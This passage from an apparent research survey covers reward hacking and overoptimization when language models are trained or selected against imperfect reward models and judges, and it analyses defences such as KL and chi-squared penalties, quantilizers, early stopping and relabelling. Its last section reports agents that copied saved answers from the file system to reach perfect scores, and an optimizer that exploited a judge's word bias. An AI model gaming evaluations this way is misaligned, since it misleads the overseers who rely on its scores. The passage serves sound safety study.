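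Kwa and colleagues proved that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the base policy, then for any target average and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. The result needs no independence assumption, and they extended it to language models whose proxy reward depends only on the finished text. If the gold reward is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the base policy has nearly the same average gold reward. The proxy reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while the gold reward is no better than before training, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. In the tilting formula, Z is infinite, so the penalized objective has no maximum for any β.

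The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed β, both the score and the divergence would keep growing, which could allow the true value to rise too. They are more worried about methods that hold the divergence at a fixed level. A policy can then raise its score by making its exploits more severe, and offset the added divergence by producing exploits less often or giving up some quality in its ordinary outputs. Giving up quality lowers the average score least when a few huge errors dominate that average.

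*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post about the same result, says such a policy would be hard to recognise from its outputs because it nearly always behaves like the base policy. A commenter objected that training would have to sample the extreme outputs, and that their scores would be obvious outliers. This objection is strong for current methods, because a run that draws 100,000 responses from the base policy has about one chance in ten million of including an error from the last row of the table. Training could still approach such outputs through a series of more common ones, but a developer who watched the highest scores would have many opportunities to notice.

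### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens in addition to the 16,000 ordinary texts already mentioned. One model, with 1.4 billion parameters, gave approximately normal scores. The scores from the other, Starling 7B-alpha, had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the diagnostics were inconclusive about whether the tail was heavy in the technical sense.

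Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that produced the best sequence 1 percent of the time would be 13.35 nats from the base policy, yet its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Selecting ordinary high-scoring outputs would raise the average far more for the same divergence. The search did not find the extreme errors at low divergence that the theorem requires, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. The divergence was also calculated for one exact sequence, and a class of similar sequences could be much more probable under the base policy.

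In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But they also describe attacks that search directly among tokens and find nonsensical text with abnormally high scores.

Zhang and colleagues created heavy tails artificially to study them under controlled conditions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps, using a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy and a stronger reward model as the gold standard. In some runs they raised the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. With the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004, but the ranking of responses stays the same.

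With a KL penalty and β = 1, the gold reward rose and then collapsed when the scores were transformed to have heavy tails. No collapse was reported for the untransformed scores, which is some evidence that a KL penalty can be adequate when tails are light. However, every run used β = 1, so the comparison does not show what would have happened without a penalty. The transformation also makes high scores much larger relative to the penalty, so the shape of the tail may not be the only cause of the collapse.

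Because this transformation preserves the ranking, it would have no effect on best-of-n. A developer can also do the opposite and squeeze the scores into a fixed range, which rules out the unlimited form of catastrophic Goodhart. But this has a drawback where real outcomes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to consider huge gains or losses if its developers clipped the reward. A bounded score also doesn't prevent ordinary exploitation. Wang's judges gave scores between 0 and 1, and the policies still exploited them.

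### KL penalties in training experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tested the penalty with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Varying the penalty's weight made no measurable difference to the gold reward at a given KL divergence. A penalized policy that settled at some divergence had about the same gold reward as an unpenalized policy that passed through it, so the penalty's effect resembled early stopping.

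The penalized policies reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence but no higher gold reward, so the extra proxy reward was exploitation. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments, though they warned that the result might be especially sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves from the previous policy, which slows the growth of the KL divergence from the initial policy. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

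Liu and colleagues found much the same with a judge larger than the policy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B against their non-reasoning 14-billion-parameter judge, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Every policy showed similar reward hacking according to the gold evaluator. Zhao and colleagues also used a small KL penalty in the run where the policy ended up answering "Thought Process:". Weak penalties cannot be relied on to prevent exploitation. A much stronger penalty might have prevented it, but might also have prevented most of the learning.

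*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) helps explain why a strong penalty can either help or hurt. It covers training in which one network learns from many prompts at once, so what it learns on one prompt affects the others. This can change the mix of correct answers and exploits among the outputs the evaluator accepts, whereas the ideal tilted policy would leave that mix unchanged. A KL penalty pulls the mix back towards the base policy's.

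In one setting, training without a strong penalty favoured correct answers and reached 97.8 percent accuracy. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy to 82.1 percent. In other settings, training with plain gradient descent produced only exploits, so returning to the base policy's mix of answers would have been a large improvement. Without an answer key, a developer may not know which situation applies.

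Projects differ on whether to use a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that GRPO originally included one to prevent reward hacking, but that some recent projects, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, leave it out.

### Chi-squared penalties and quantilizers

KL divergence is a weak defence against rare errors because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio π/π₀. Making an output 10,000 times as probable adds only 9.2 to that logarithm, and the output counts only as often as the new policy produces it. Chi-squared divergence squares the ratio instead:

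χ² = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1

If an error has a finite standard deviation under the base policy, its average rises by at most that standard deviation times √χ², even if its tails are heavy. The 1/t² example does not quite qualify, because its variance is infinite. Even so, its chi-squared divergence is about 100 in all three rows of the earlier table, so exploiting rarer errors does not reduce this divergence the way it reduces KL.

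Under a chi-squared constraint, the optimal policy gives no probability to outputs below some threshold score. Above the threshold, it multiplies each base probability by an amount proportional to how far the score exceeds the threshold. An output 2 points above the threshold therefore gets twice the multiplier of an output 1 point above it. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the same one-point difference makes the multiplier about 22,000 times larger.

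Chi-squared divergence is in the Rényi family of divergences, which range from KL divergence at order 1 to the logarithm of the largest probability ratio at infinite order. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with artificially heavy tails, penalties of orders 2 to 10 largely prevented the collapse, and the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off. Some of this stability may come from a stronger penalty, because raising the order at the same β never reduces the penalty on a given policy. Their theorem limits the rise in proxy reward for some heavy tails, but it does not cover tails as heavy as 1/t² or guarantee any rise in gold reward.

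The strictest approach is to cap the probability ratio itself. Jessica Taylor proposed this in 2016 with quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's outputs by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. No output becomes more than 1/q times as probable as before. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average cost under the base policy

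With q = 1 percent, a disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy can rise to at most a one-in-10,000 chance, even if an adversary chose the evaluator's errors.

The top-1-percent policy has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, a chi-squared divergence of 99 and a largest probability ratio of 100. The table compares what an optimizer could do with each of these figures as a limit. The last column assumes that the true value and the error are independent and normal, each with standard deviation 1, and that the policy maximizes the average score.

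| Limit | Highest possible rate of a one-in-a-million error | Average true value achieved |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | 38% | 2.15 |
| Chi-squared divergence of 99 | 1.0% | 1.95 |
| Probability ratio of 100 | 0.01% | 1.88 |

The cap reduces the worst case by a factor of about 3,800 and the improvement by 12 percent. This is a good tradeoff if rare errors are the main concern.

A cap is much harder to apply to a trained policy, because the probability ratios of individual tokens multiply over a response. If training makes each token half a percent more likely, a response of 1,000 tokens becomes about 146 times as probable, which exceeds a cap of 100. The cap is therefore more practical as a rule for choosing among samples.

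A quantilizer's guarantee also limits only how much worse it can do than the base policy. If the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed and q is very small, the quantilizer selects mostly for error, as best-of-n does when n is very large, and its average true value returns to the base policy's.

### Best-of-n with a fixed cap

Ordinary best-of-n caps the probability ratio at n, so each extra sample loosens the cap. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) presents a method whose cap doesn't depend on the number of samples. The method draws n outputs, keeps the top n/M by score, and returns one of them at random. With n = 1,024 and M = 16, it picks at random from the best 64. As n grows, the method approaches a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

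They measure quality by win rate, the probability that a selected output is truly better than a random output from the base policy. Let ε be the probability that the evaluator and the true reward disagree about which of two random base-policy outputs is better. Up to constant factors, the method's win rate falls short of that of any chosen comparison policy by at most

Mε + 1/n + (the part of the comparison policy that lies beyond the cap)

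The last term is the part of the comparison policy's probability that exceeds M times the base probability, summed over outputs. It measures the improvement that the cap rules out. With the cap fixed, extra samples never weaken the guarantee. The corresponding bound for ordinary best-of-n replaces Mε with nε times a logarithmic factor, so it gets worse as n grows.

In this rare case, the evaluator's average accuracy directly limits the damage. Halving ε lets a developer double M without changing the error term. But M must stay small for realistic judges. If a judge disagrees with the truth on 10 percent of pairs, Mε reaches 1 at M = 10, and the bound is no longer informative. Sriraman and Block also proved that no method of sampling and scoring can avoid this trade-off in the worst case.

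With a perfect evaluator, the cap reduces the win rate against the base policy only modestly. The capped method's win rate approaches 1 − 1/(2M), or 96.9 percent for M = 16, while ordinary best-of-1,000 wins 99.9 percent of the time. The developer still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n, with a well-chosen n, to remain the main method wherever developers do not need performance to hold up as n grows.

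Win rate also counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one both as one loss, so a policy with a high win rate can still produce rare disasters. The quantilizer's bound on average harm is the more relevant guarantee for those cases.

Audrey Huang and colleagues earlier proposed a version of best-of-n with a chi-squared penalty, which also doesn't get worse as n grows. It has strong guarantees for average reward when the evaluator's mean squared error is small. Sriraman and Block report that, in practice, ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly gave better results or needed fewer samples. They also constructed cases where the chi-squared version's shortfall from the best achievable win rate exceeds that of their own method by an arbitrarily large factor.

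### Pessimism towards unusual outputs

Caps and divergence penalties apply to all improbable outputs, including excellent ones. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try to penalize only the outputs that the evaluator is likely to judge unreliably. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's predictions tend to be poor on unfamiliar responses. They then select responses by the reward model's score minus a multiple of the prediction error.

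They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 samples per problem. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on competition mathematics (MATH-500) and on reasoning tasks outside mathematics (BigBench-Hard). Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
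|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty raised the peak on all three datasets and greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K, so it did not visibly limit improvement. But on the two harder datasets, ignoring the reward model's score worked better than using it. The results on those two datasets are stronger evidence of how poor this reward model was than of how well pessimism combines with a decent one.

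The penalty may also have worked partly by detecting bad formatting. In an example from the paper, the response that the reward model ranked highest among 1,000 was a long, wrong solution that did not use the required answer format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. Detecting bad formatting is useful on a benchmark with a standard format, but it is not the same as detecting a subtle mistake.

Accuracy changed little once the penalty had at least 60 percent of the weight. On GSM8K at n = 512, it was 71.2 percent with no penalty, 76.0 percent at a penalty weight of 40 percent, and 80 to 81 percent at weights of 60 to 100 percent. A more accurate predictor gave slightly worse results, apparently because it also predicted unusual responses well and so failed to flag them.

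Yu and colleagues prove their theoretical guarantee only for a simplified setting where the true reward is linear, and under strong assumptions about the outputs and both networks. In that setting, the advantage over ordinary best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √(ln n), and the selected output comes close to the best of the n in relative terms.

They call Audrey Huang and colleagues' chi-squared method too conservative because it penalises good responses that are slightly unusual. Their own penalty could do the same wherever good answers look unfamiliar. Correct solutions to school mathematics problems mostly resemble one another, but the answers people would approve of after long reflection might differ greatly from typical ones. A penalty on unfamiliarity would then favour conventional opinion.

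### Errors that are already common

All these methods assume that the base policy rarely makes the errors in question. But with Wang's matched policy and judge, mistakes that the judge accepted made up about 28 percent of answers from the start, and a KL divergence of 0.17 nats can be enough to double that share. A KL budget small enough to prevent this would also rule out best-of-2, which uses 0.19 nats. A quantilizer with q = 50 percent could also double the share, even though it discards only the lower-scoring half of the outputs.

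These figures are worst cases. A policy may use most of its allowed departure from the base policy to improve, but the constraints cannot ensure this. Pessimism has a similar limitation, because a predictor trained on the policy's typical responses would have seen many mistakes like those that Wang's judges accepted.

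## Whether search in practice stays small enough

A developer who cannot make an evaluator robust may still be safe if the evaluator withstands the selection that people actually apply. That selection is limited, because best-of-n sampling looks at only n of an astronomically large number of possible outputs and every training run ends at some point. On this view, an evaluator whose worst errors first appear at a million samples is good enough for someone who draws 16, although stronger selection would eventually defeat it.

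### How much optimization recent experiments apply

For best-of-n, the number of samples gives an upper bound on the KL divergence, so the conversion to bits is straightforward.

| Experiment | Largest n | KL divergence in nats, at most | In bits, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, programs judged by their own author | 16 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* | 75 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
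| Gui and colleagues, mathematics | 256 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Yu and colleagues | 512 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| Yano and colleagues | 8,192 | 8.0 | 11.6 |

Most of these experiments used a large n to find failures, so ordinary use probably involves fewer samples. Even at n = 8,192, an error with a base probability of one in a billion would appear in fewer than one selected output in 100,000. If an evaluator's serious errors are that rare, best-of-n search in practice stays small enough to avoid nearly all of them.

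For reinforcement learning, selection pressure can be expressed in bits only if KL divergence was measured. In two of Wang's pairs of policy and judge, the false-positive rate had risen 30 percent of the way from its initial value to 100 percent by the time the policy had moved 7 to 11 bits in one pair and 19 to 23 bits in the other. Best-of-n would need about 20 million samples to reach 23 bits, though KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

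The number of responses in a training run does not convert to bits, because every update changes the policy that generates the next batch. Huang and colleagues' policy generated about 3.7 million responses before it began to exploit its judge. This would equal about 22 bits (2²² is about 4 million) only if all the responses had come from the base policy and training had kept the best one.

The number of responses also does not predict exploitation. In Wang's matched pair, the judge's false-positive rate was halfway to 100 percent after about 1,300 responses, whereas Lyu and colleagues' unseeded controls showed no exploitation after 76,800. Wang's policy was already making mistakes that its judge accepted, while Lyu and colleagues' policy almost never produced the patterns that their judge would have wrongly accepted. The amount of search that is small enough therefore can't be given as a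 fixed number of steps or samples. It depends on how common the errors are at the start, which a developer without an answer key does not know. All of these are also research experiments, and commercial training may involve far more optimization.

### Stopping before quality falls

Early stopping is the obvious way to keep optimization small, and it does not have to be precise. Suppose a developer stops at a fraction f of the distance at which the gold reward peaks, where distance is d, the square root of the KL divergence. Substituting this into the two laws from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the share of the peak reward that the developer obtains:

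best-of-n sampling: f(2 − f)

reinforcement learning: f(1 − ln f)

| KL divergence at stopping, relative to the peak | Share of peak reward, best-of-n | Share of peak reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| 2.25 times | 75% | 89% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping far too early sacrifices little of the improvement. For the hypothetical evaluator whose best-of-n reward peaked at 148 samples, about 6 samples already give three quarters of it. This is probably the best practical argument for the second reply, because a cautious developer can skip most of the optimization without losing much.

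But the developer still needs a rough idea of where the peak is. Halving the coefficient β moved that hypothetical peak to 24 million samples, and the developer can't infer β from the proxy reward. A developer who always stops at 6 samples would be safe with either evaluator, but would get only about 43 percent of the improvement available from the better one. These figures are also averages, and quality on some prompts may peak much sooner.

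Developers usually find the peak by measuring true quality during training. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes the time until reward hacking appears in training as the only known reliable measure of a reward model's robustness. Someone therefore has to be able to recognise reward hacking when it appears. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall, so developers who looked only at the reward would have continued training.

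Detecting that a policy's accuracy has peaked takes many labels. Suppose a policy is right about 60 percent of the time, and a developer checks a new random sample of answers at each of two checkpoints. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point fall at the 5 percent significance level, the developer must check about 380 answers per checkpoint. Detecting a 3-point fall takes about 4,200 answers per checkpoint. Testing both checkpoints on the same problems would reduce these numbers, but a slow decline would still take many labels to detect.

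A stronger evaluator can be used in place of the labels, but it may share the weaker one's errors. For example, a developer who used the gold evaluator's scores to decide when to stop training the policy in Liu, Yu and colleagues' work that learned to refuse would have trained it to the end.

Relying less on the top score has the same difficulty. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* tried soft best-of-n on robot-control tasks at n = 75, with four settings for how strongly selection favours high scores. No setting was best for both task completion and safety under every type of evaluator error, and the paper calls the improvement modest. Khalaf and colleagues can calculate the best setting only if they have samples of the true reward.

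### Fresh labels during training

A developer can correct the evaluator and continue optimizing instead of stopping. People label outputs from the current policy, and the developer trains a new reward model on those labels and resumes optimizing the policy against it. The 2022 paper analyzes the expected effect of this procedure.

With a single reward model, the gold reward after reinforcement learning to distance d is d(α − β ln d). Suppose the developer divides the distance into k equal stretches and collects fresh labels before each one. If every new reward model has the same α and β as the first, each stretch adds

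(d/k)(α − β ln(d/k))

Adding up k of these gives

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

so relabelling raises the gold reward by βd ln k. It has no effect on the part of the evaluator's error that α captures, such as independent noise that only slows the rise in quality.

If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward with one reward model peaks at 1.36, when d is 2.72 (a KL divergence of 7.4 nats). Splitting the same distance into ten rounds adds 0.5 × 2.72 × ln 10, or 3.13, for a total of 4.49. If the developer lets each of the ten rounds run to its own peak, the total distance is 27.2 and the gold reward is 13.6, ten times the peak for one round.

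The derivation assumes that distances add up across rounds and that α and β stay constant. The first assumption is plausible for training without a KL penalty, where d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The second is a strong assumption. It requires each new reward model to be as accurate about the changed policy as the first was about the original one. It also requires the policy to have as much room to improve in the tenth round as in the first, which is no longer true once the policy answers 95 percent of problems correctly.

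The calculation also applies the law at short distances, where it is least reliable. When ten rounds split a distance of 2.72 equally, each covers only 0.07 nats, less than best-of-2 uses. Because the law's slope is infinite at zero, it predicts that reward grows without limit as the same distance is split into more rounds. The 2022 paper therefore warns that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, k.

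A law of the form d(α − βd), which fitted about as well as the logarithmic one in the later experiments on direct alignment, gives a more moderate answer. Under that law the same steps give d(α − βd/k), so relabelling divides the loss by k and the gold reward can never exceed αd. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, ten rounds raise the reward at d = 2 from 1.0 to 1.9, and the upper limit is 2.0.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated relabelling with an artificial gold reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Overoptimization shrank each round as the reward models came closer to the gold reward, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and overoptimization never disappeared. The formula predicts slow but continuing gains, with three rounds giving about half the benefit of ten. Restarting from the base policy each round was the most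 robust approach, but it limited how far the policy could improve.

Relabelling also takes a lot of time when each label requires careful thought. If each of ten rounds needed 2,000 new comparisons (roughly the minimum for a useful reward model in the 2022 experiments) and each comparison took a person three hours, the labels would take 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work. Later rounds might need fewer comparisons. Using the same language model judge to produce new labels would be much faster, but it would repeat the errors that relabelling is supposed to remove.

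### Whether correction can keep up

Adam Gleave, who also worked on the Go attacks, argued in the FAR AI essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that relabelling might be too slow. He expected "helper" systems, such as reward models, that train or check a main system to remain exploitable even as they became more capable. He gave a 20 percent chance that someone would solve this problem before AI transforms society and a 35 percent chance that nobody ever would. Human feedback during training would help, he wrote, but the main system might exploit a reward model faster than people could correct it.

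The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in the comments. He argued that a reward model only has to be right about the outputs the current policy tends to produce. If the policy finds an error, the resulting outputs appear among those that people label, and the next reward model learns not to reward them. He wrote that "each human update lets you optimize a bit more against the reward model". A reward model that is easy to exploit would need more frequent labels, which Greenblatt regarded as a cost rather than a danger. He also expected larger models to need fewer labels.

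Gleave agreed that enough rounds would probably produce an accurate reward model, but thought the number of labels could be prohibitive. That number depends on whether each correction teaches the reward model to recognise a whole family of errors or only the corrected example. In his worst case it grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task, and in the better case only linearly. He also pointed out that adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that fool it, had made models harder to attack but not secure. A later experiment in Go supports him, since a new adversary beat a program that had been through nine rounds of such training. The experiment is weaker evidence against Greenblatt, whose argument requires a reward model to hold up only until the next correction.

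They also disagreed about what would happen if correction fell behind. Gleave described a developer who wants a model to far outperform people at some task. What the model learned from human text is not enough for this, so it needs a long period of reinforcement learning, and people cannot supply labels quickly enough. Greenblatt thought the result would be a poor product and developers would have strong commercial reasons to fix it early. Gleave worried more that mistaken rewards could create a part of the system that works against its developers, and that later corrections might teach that part to hide instead of removing it. Neither offered direct evidence on this point.

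Gleave suggested a way to reduce the risk. The developer trains a policy against the current reward model, collects human feedback on the result, and uses that feedback to correct the reward model. The developer then returns the policy to its earlier checkpoint and retrains it with the corrected reward model, moving on only once people approve of the result. This method resembles the restarts that worked best in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* and, like them, would slow progress.

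Greenblatt's argument assumes that people recognise errors when they see them and, as he acknowledged, that the AI cannot fool the people who label its outputs. In a later discussion, Gleave accepted that for ordinary RLHF the problem comes down to the number of labels. At worst, he wrote, the policy would bounce from one error to another, making it useless but probably not very dangerous. He thought the argument failed when outputs are too complex for a person to judge, whereas Greenblatt expected similar reasoning to cover methods in which AI systems help people judge.

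This last disagreement matters most for predictions of what people would approve of on reflection. Relabelling can remove the false positives that a few hours of thought will expose, but not errors that people would notice only after a year, however often they update the evaluator.

### Whether a well-trained agent needs a robust grader

Alex Turner's view that a well-designed agent doesn't need a robust grader depends on the agent caring about the thing being graded rather than the grade. Such an agent has no reason to look for the grader's errors.

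He illustrates this with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or about actually working hard. In the first case, she would have to correctly judge every plan the child could think of, including plans that only look like hard work. In the second, the child would not be drawn to such plans.

Turner accepts that such an agent is still subject to the optimizer's curse, but says the size of the problem varies. A researcher choosing among three projects might misjudge one because of a bad mood, but the mistake is seldom serious because the researcher did not search millions of projects for the one most likely to mislead. Turner expects an agent that can think about its own thinking to avoid plans that would fool it, since being fooled would get it less of what it wants. Its values also need not be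 exact. Two people who love sweets in slightly different ways will both end up with plenty of sweets.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that plans are strongly selected in either design. A useful AI must find plans that work unusually well, so something has to pick them out. If an agent compares only two or three plans, most of the selection has already happened in the process that proposed them, so the small number of options does not by itself make the agent safe.

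Shah also argued that developers can make the same mistakes when they instil values as when they build a grader. Suppose a developer wants an agent to value diamonds, but mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewards a plan that produced the pictures. The agent may come to value pictures, and will then pursue them with all its ability. Shah also disagreed that a grader must be perfect, arguing, as in the second reply, that it only has to be robust enough that the agent cannot exploit its errors.

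Turner answered that both designs face the problem of instilling the right aim, but that using a grader adds a second problem, because one badly overrated plan can ruin the outcome. Shah thought the second problem would add almost no difficulty for anyone who had solved the first, since both require the same tools.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, raised a related objection. An agent might find a strange object that fits its own concept of a diamond but not its developer's. The agent would regard this as a clever idea, while the developer would call it an exploit. Removing the separate grader from the design therefore doesn't remove the conflict between them. Byrnes also thought that Turner's criticisms applied mainly to simple graders that nobody updates. Turner later clarified that someone who chooses the most enjoyable of five plans is not thereby a grader-optimizer in his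 sense. He uses the term for someone whose only goal is to find the plan they would rate most highly.

Much of this dispute is about how a finished agent thinks. Turner set aside the use of a grader in training, so his argument can't show that training won't exploit a grader's errors. Shah's example of the pictures is a false positive that occurs during training.

The argument does support the narrower claim that a policy that does not aim for a high score will not deliberately search for the judge's errors on top of the selection the developer applies. If Turner is right that developers can train such policies, the number of samples or the KL divergence is a reasonable guide to the danger. But those figures could greatly understate the danger if developers instead produce policies that aim for high scores.

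### Selection that accumulates over a project

Even without such a policy, total selection can be much larger than n measures, because developers also select among training runs, prompts and checkpoints. Gleave notes that a helper system adds some selection pressure whenever it decides whether to abort a run or change the run's settings, even if it never supplies a reward. He compares this to researchers overfitting to a test set by consulting it too often.

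Suppose a team trains 32 policies and keeps the one that its judge scores highest. This can make any given kind of policy up to 32 times as likely, which is 5 bits, although the KL divergence is at most 3.6 bits. If each run has a 1 in 32 chance of discovering an exploit that beats every honest policy's score, the team will end up with an exploiting policy 64 percent of the time. Runs can differ in this way. Three of Zhou's five runs with a Gemma model showed exploitation, and choosing among the five by the judge's acceptance rate would favour those three.

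The limits multiply when a developer makes several such choices:

| Choice made with the same evaluator | Greatest increase in probability | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 training runs | 32 times | 5 |
| Best of 8 checkpoints in that run | 8 times | 3 |
| Best of 16 outputs from that checkpoint | 16 times | 4 |
| All three together | 4,096 times | 12 |

The last row is an upper limit, measured against choosing the run, checkpoint and output at random. Choosing among checkpoints from one run usually adds less than 3 bits because they resemble one another. But a developer who reports only the final step would describe the whole process as best-of-16. Small decisions also count, since ten choices between two options, all made by the same judge, can add as much as 10 bits.

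Accumulation can also remove the cap that makes best-of-n comparatively safe. Gleave suggests training a model to imitate the results of best-of-n, so that users need not generate n samples each time. Doing this once preserves the cap if the imitation is accurate. If a developer runs five rounds with n = 16, each starting from the previous model, the cap rises to 16⁵, or about a million. The procedure is then a form of training, with comparable selection pressure.

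A developer can limit accumulation by using a different evaluator to choose among finished runs. This helps only to the extent that the two evaluators make different mistakes, and in several of the experiments above, a trick learned against one judge also worked on others.

### Policies that reason their way to an error

All of these calculations use a fixed base rate for an error, but a capable model can change that rate. If a policy produces an error once in a million outputs, best-of-n needs about 693,000 samples for even odds of finding it. A policy that can work out what the judge rewards might produce the same error once in 20 outputs, and then 14 samples are enough for the same odds. The search then happens in the model's reasoning rather than in the sampling, so n no longer measures it.

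In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi describes a prompt optimizer in which one language model diagnoses the cases that a judge marked as failures, and another rewrites the prompt of the system under test. Runs took roughly five rounds. If the score served only to decide whether to keep or undo each change, five rounds would amount to at most 5 bits of selection. The optimizer still found the vocabulary change described earlier, which more than tripled the judge's pass rate without improving precision. Nothing had directed it to the judge's bias toward certain words, but it could draw on the diagnoses, which contain much more information than a yes or no.

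The evidence comes from one developer's internal system, with one family of models and mostly fewer than 20 cases per test suite. It does not establish how often an optimizer finds such a shortcut. Across about 50 rounds on ten suites, Wahi's automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes, six of which were ordinary failures that had lowered the pass rate.

On the largest suite, optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 cases that the optimizer never saw. Wahi takes this as evidence of real improvement. The similar gains do make memorization unlikely, but they cannot rule out exploitation, because a language model judge scored both sets. A style of writing that misleads the judge on the training cases would mislead it on the others too.

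The most dramatic figures in Wahi's account came from agents copying saved answers, not from a weakness in the judge. On a suite of 47 contract-analysis cases, some agents passed 100 percent, compared with 68.1 percent (32 cases) in a clean test. The agents had access to the file system, where they found saved results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. The judge correctly found that the answers matched. Runs with this exploit scored 100 percent on all six suites where it occurred. The clean test removed the agents' tools, which may have lowered their honest performance, so the exploit could have inflated scores on the contract suite by less than 32 percentage points.

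Keeping n small would not have prevented this, because an agent that can look for the answer needs only one attempt. Wahi discovered the exploit through a mistake in the test suite. One of the 47 cases required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No agent analysing the text honestly would do that, so a perfect score was possible only by cheating. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately. A developer could do something similar for judgments about considered approval by including a few outputs that are certainly bad, even without knowing the right verdict on the rest. This would catch a policy that has learned to win approval for anything, but not one that errs only on questions nobody can yet answer.
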